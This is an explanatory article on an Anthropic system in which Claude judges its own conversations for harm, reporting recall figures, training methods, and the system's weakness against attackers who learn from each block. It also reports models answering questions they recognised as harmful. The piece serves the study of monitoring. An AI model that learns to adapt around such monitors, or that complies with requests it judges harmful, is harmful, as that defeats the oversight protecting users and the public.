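In Anthropic's self-assessment system, the model that answered the user also judges the conversation, so the first classifier isn't needed. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra computing because the results of processing the conversation are still in memory. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, puts the increase at under 2%.

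Asking a model to judge harmfulness separately can help even when the same model writes the answers. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the questions it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Zhang and colleagues make clear that these figures compare one model with another. They therefore leave out any harm that both models miss. Suppose that 100 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier correctly flags 80. Self-assessment catches about 62 of those 80. Its true recall is then 62% if it misses the other 20 harmful conversations and 82% if it catches them all, although the comparison would count those 20 catches as false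 positives.

The approach works better with larger models. 凤凰网 describes a test of four models of different sizes, in which recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. This is the best evidence here that more capable models need less help from specialized classifiers, and it suggests that comparisons with 2025 models such as GPT-5-mini are dated.

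But self-assessment takes training. Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, assess conversations against the full safety rules, then trained Claude to reproduce those assessments, followed by reinforcement learning. As in BARRED, a large model reads the policy and its judgments become training data. When Anthropic removed all examples of fraud from the training data, Claude still caught 80% to 90% of fraud, so the training carried over to a harm it hadn't covered.

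Self-assessment is much less effective at blocking attacks. 凤凰网 reports that using it in real time lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers can learn from each block. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background and looks for accounts with repeated flags. According to Zhang and colleagues, self-assessment has also helped improve the company's other classifiers.

These results mostly concern users who ask for something harmful. Subtly harmful outputs are harder for a model to identify in its own answers, because the user's question may be innocent and the harm may be unintended. A model that recommends putting three months' emergency savings into one company's shares presumably classifies that advice as acceptable, and may well do so again when it checks its answer.
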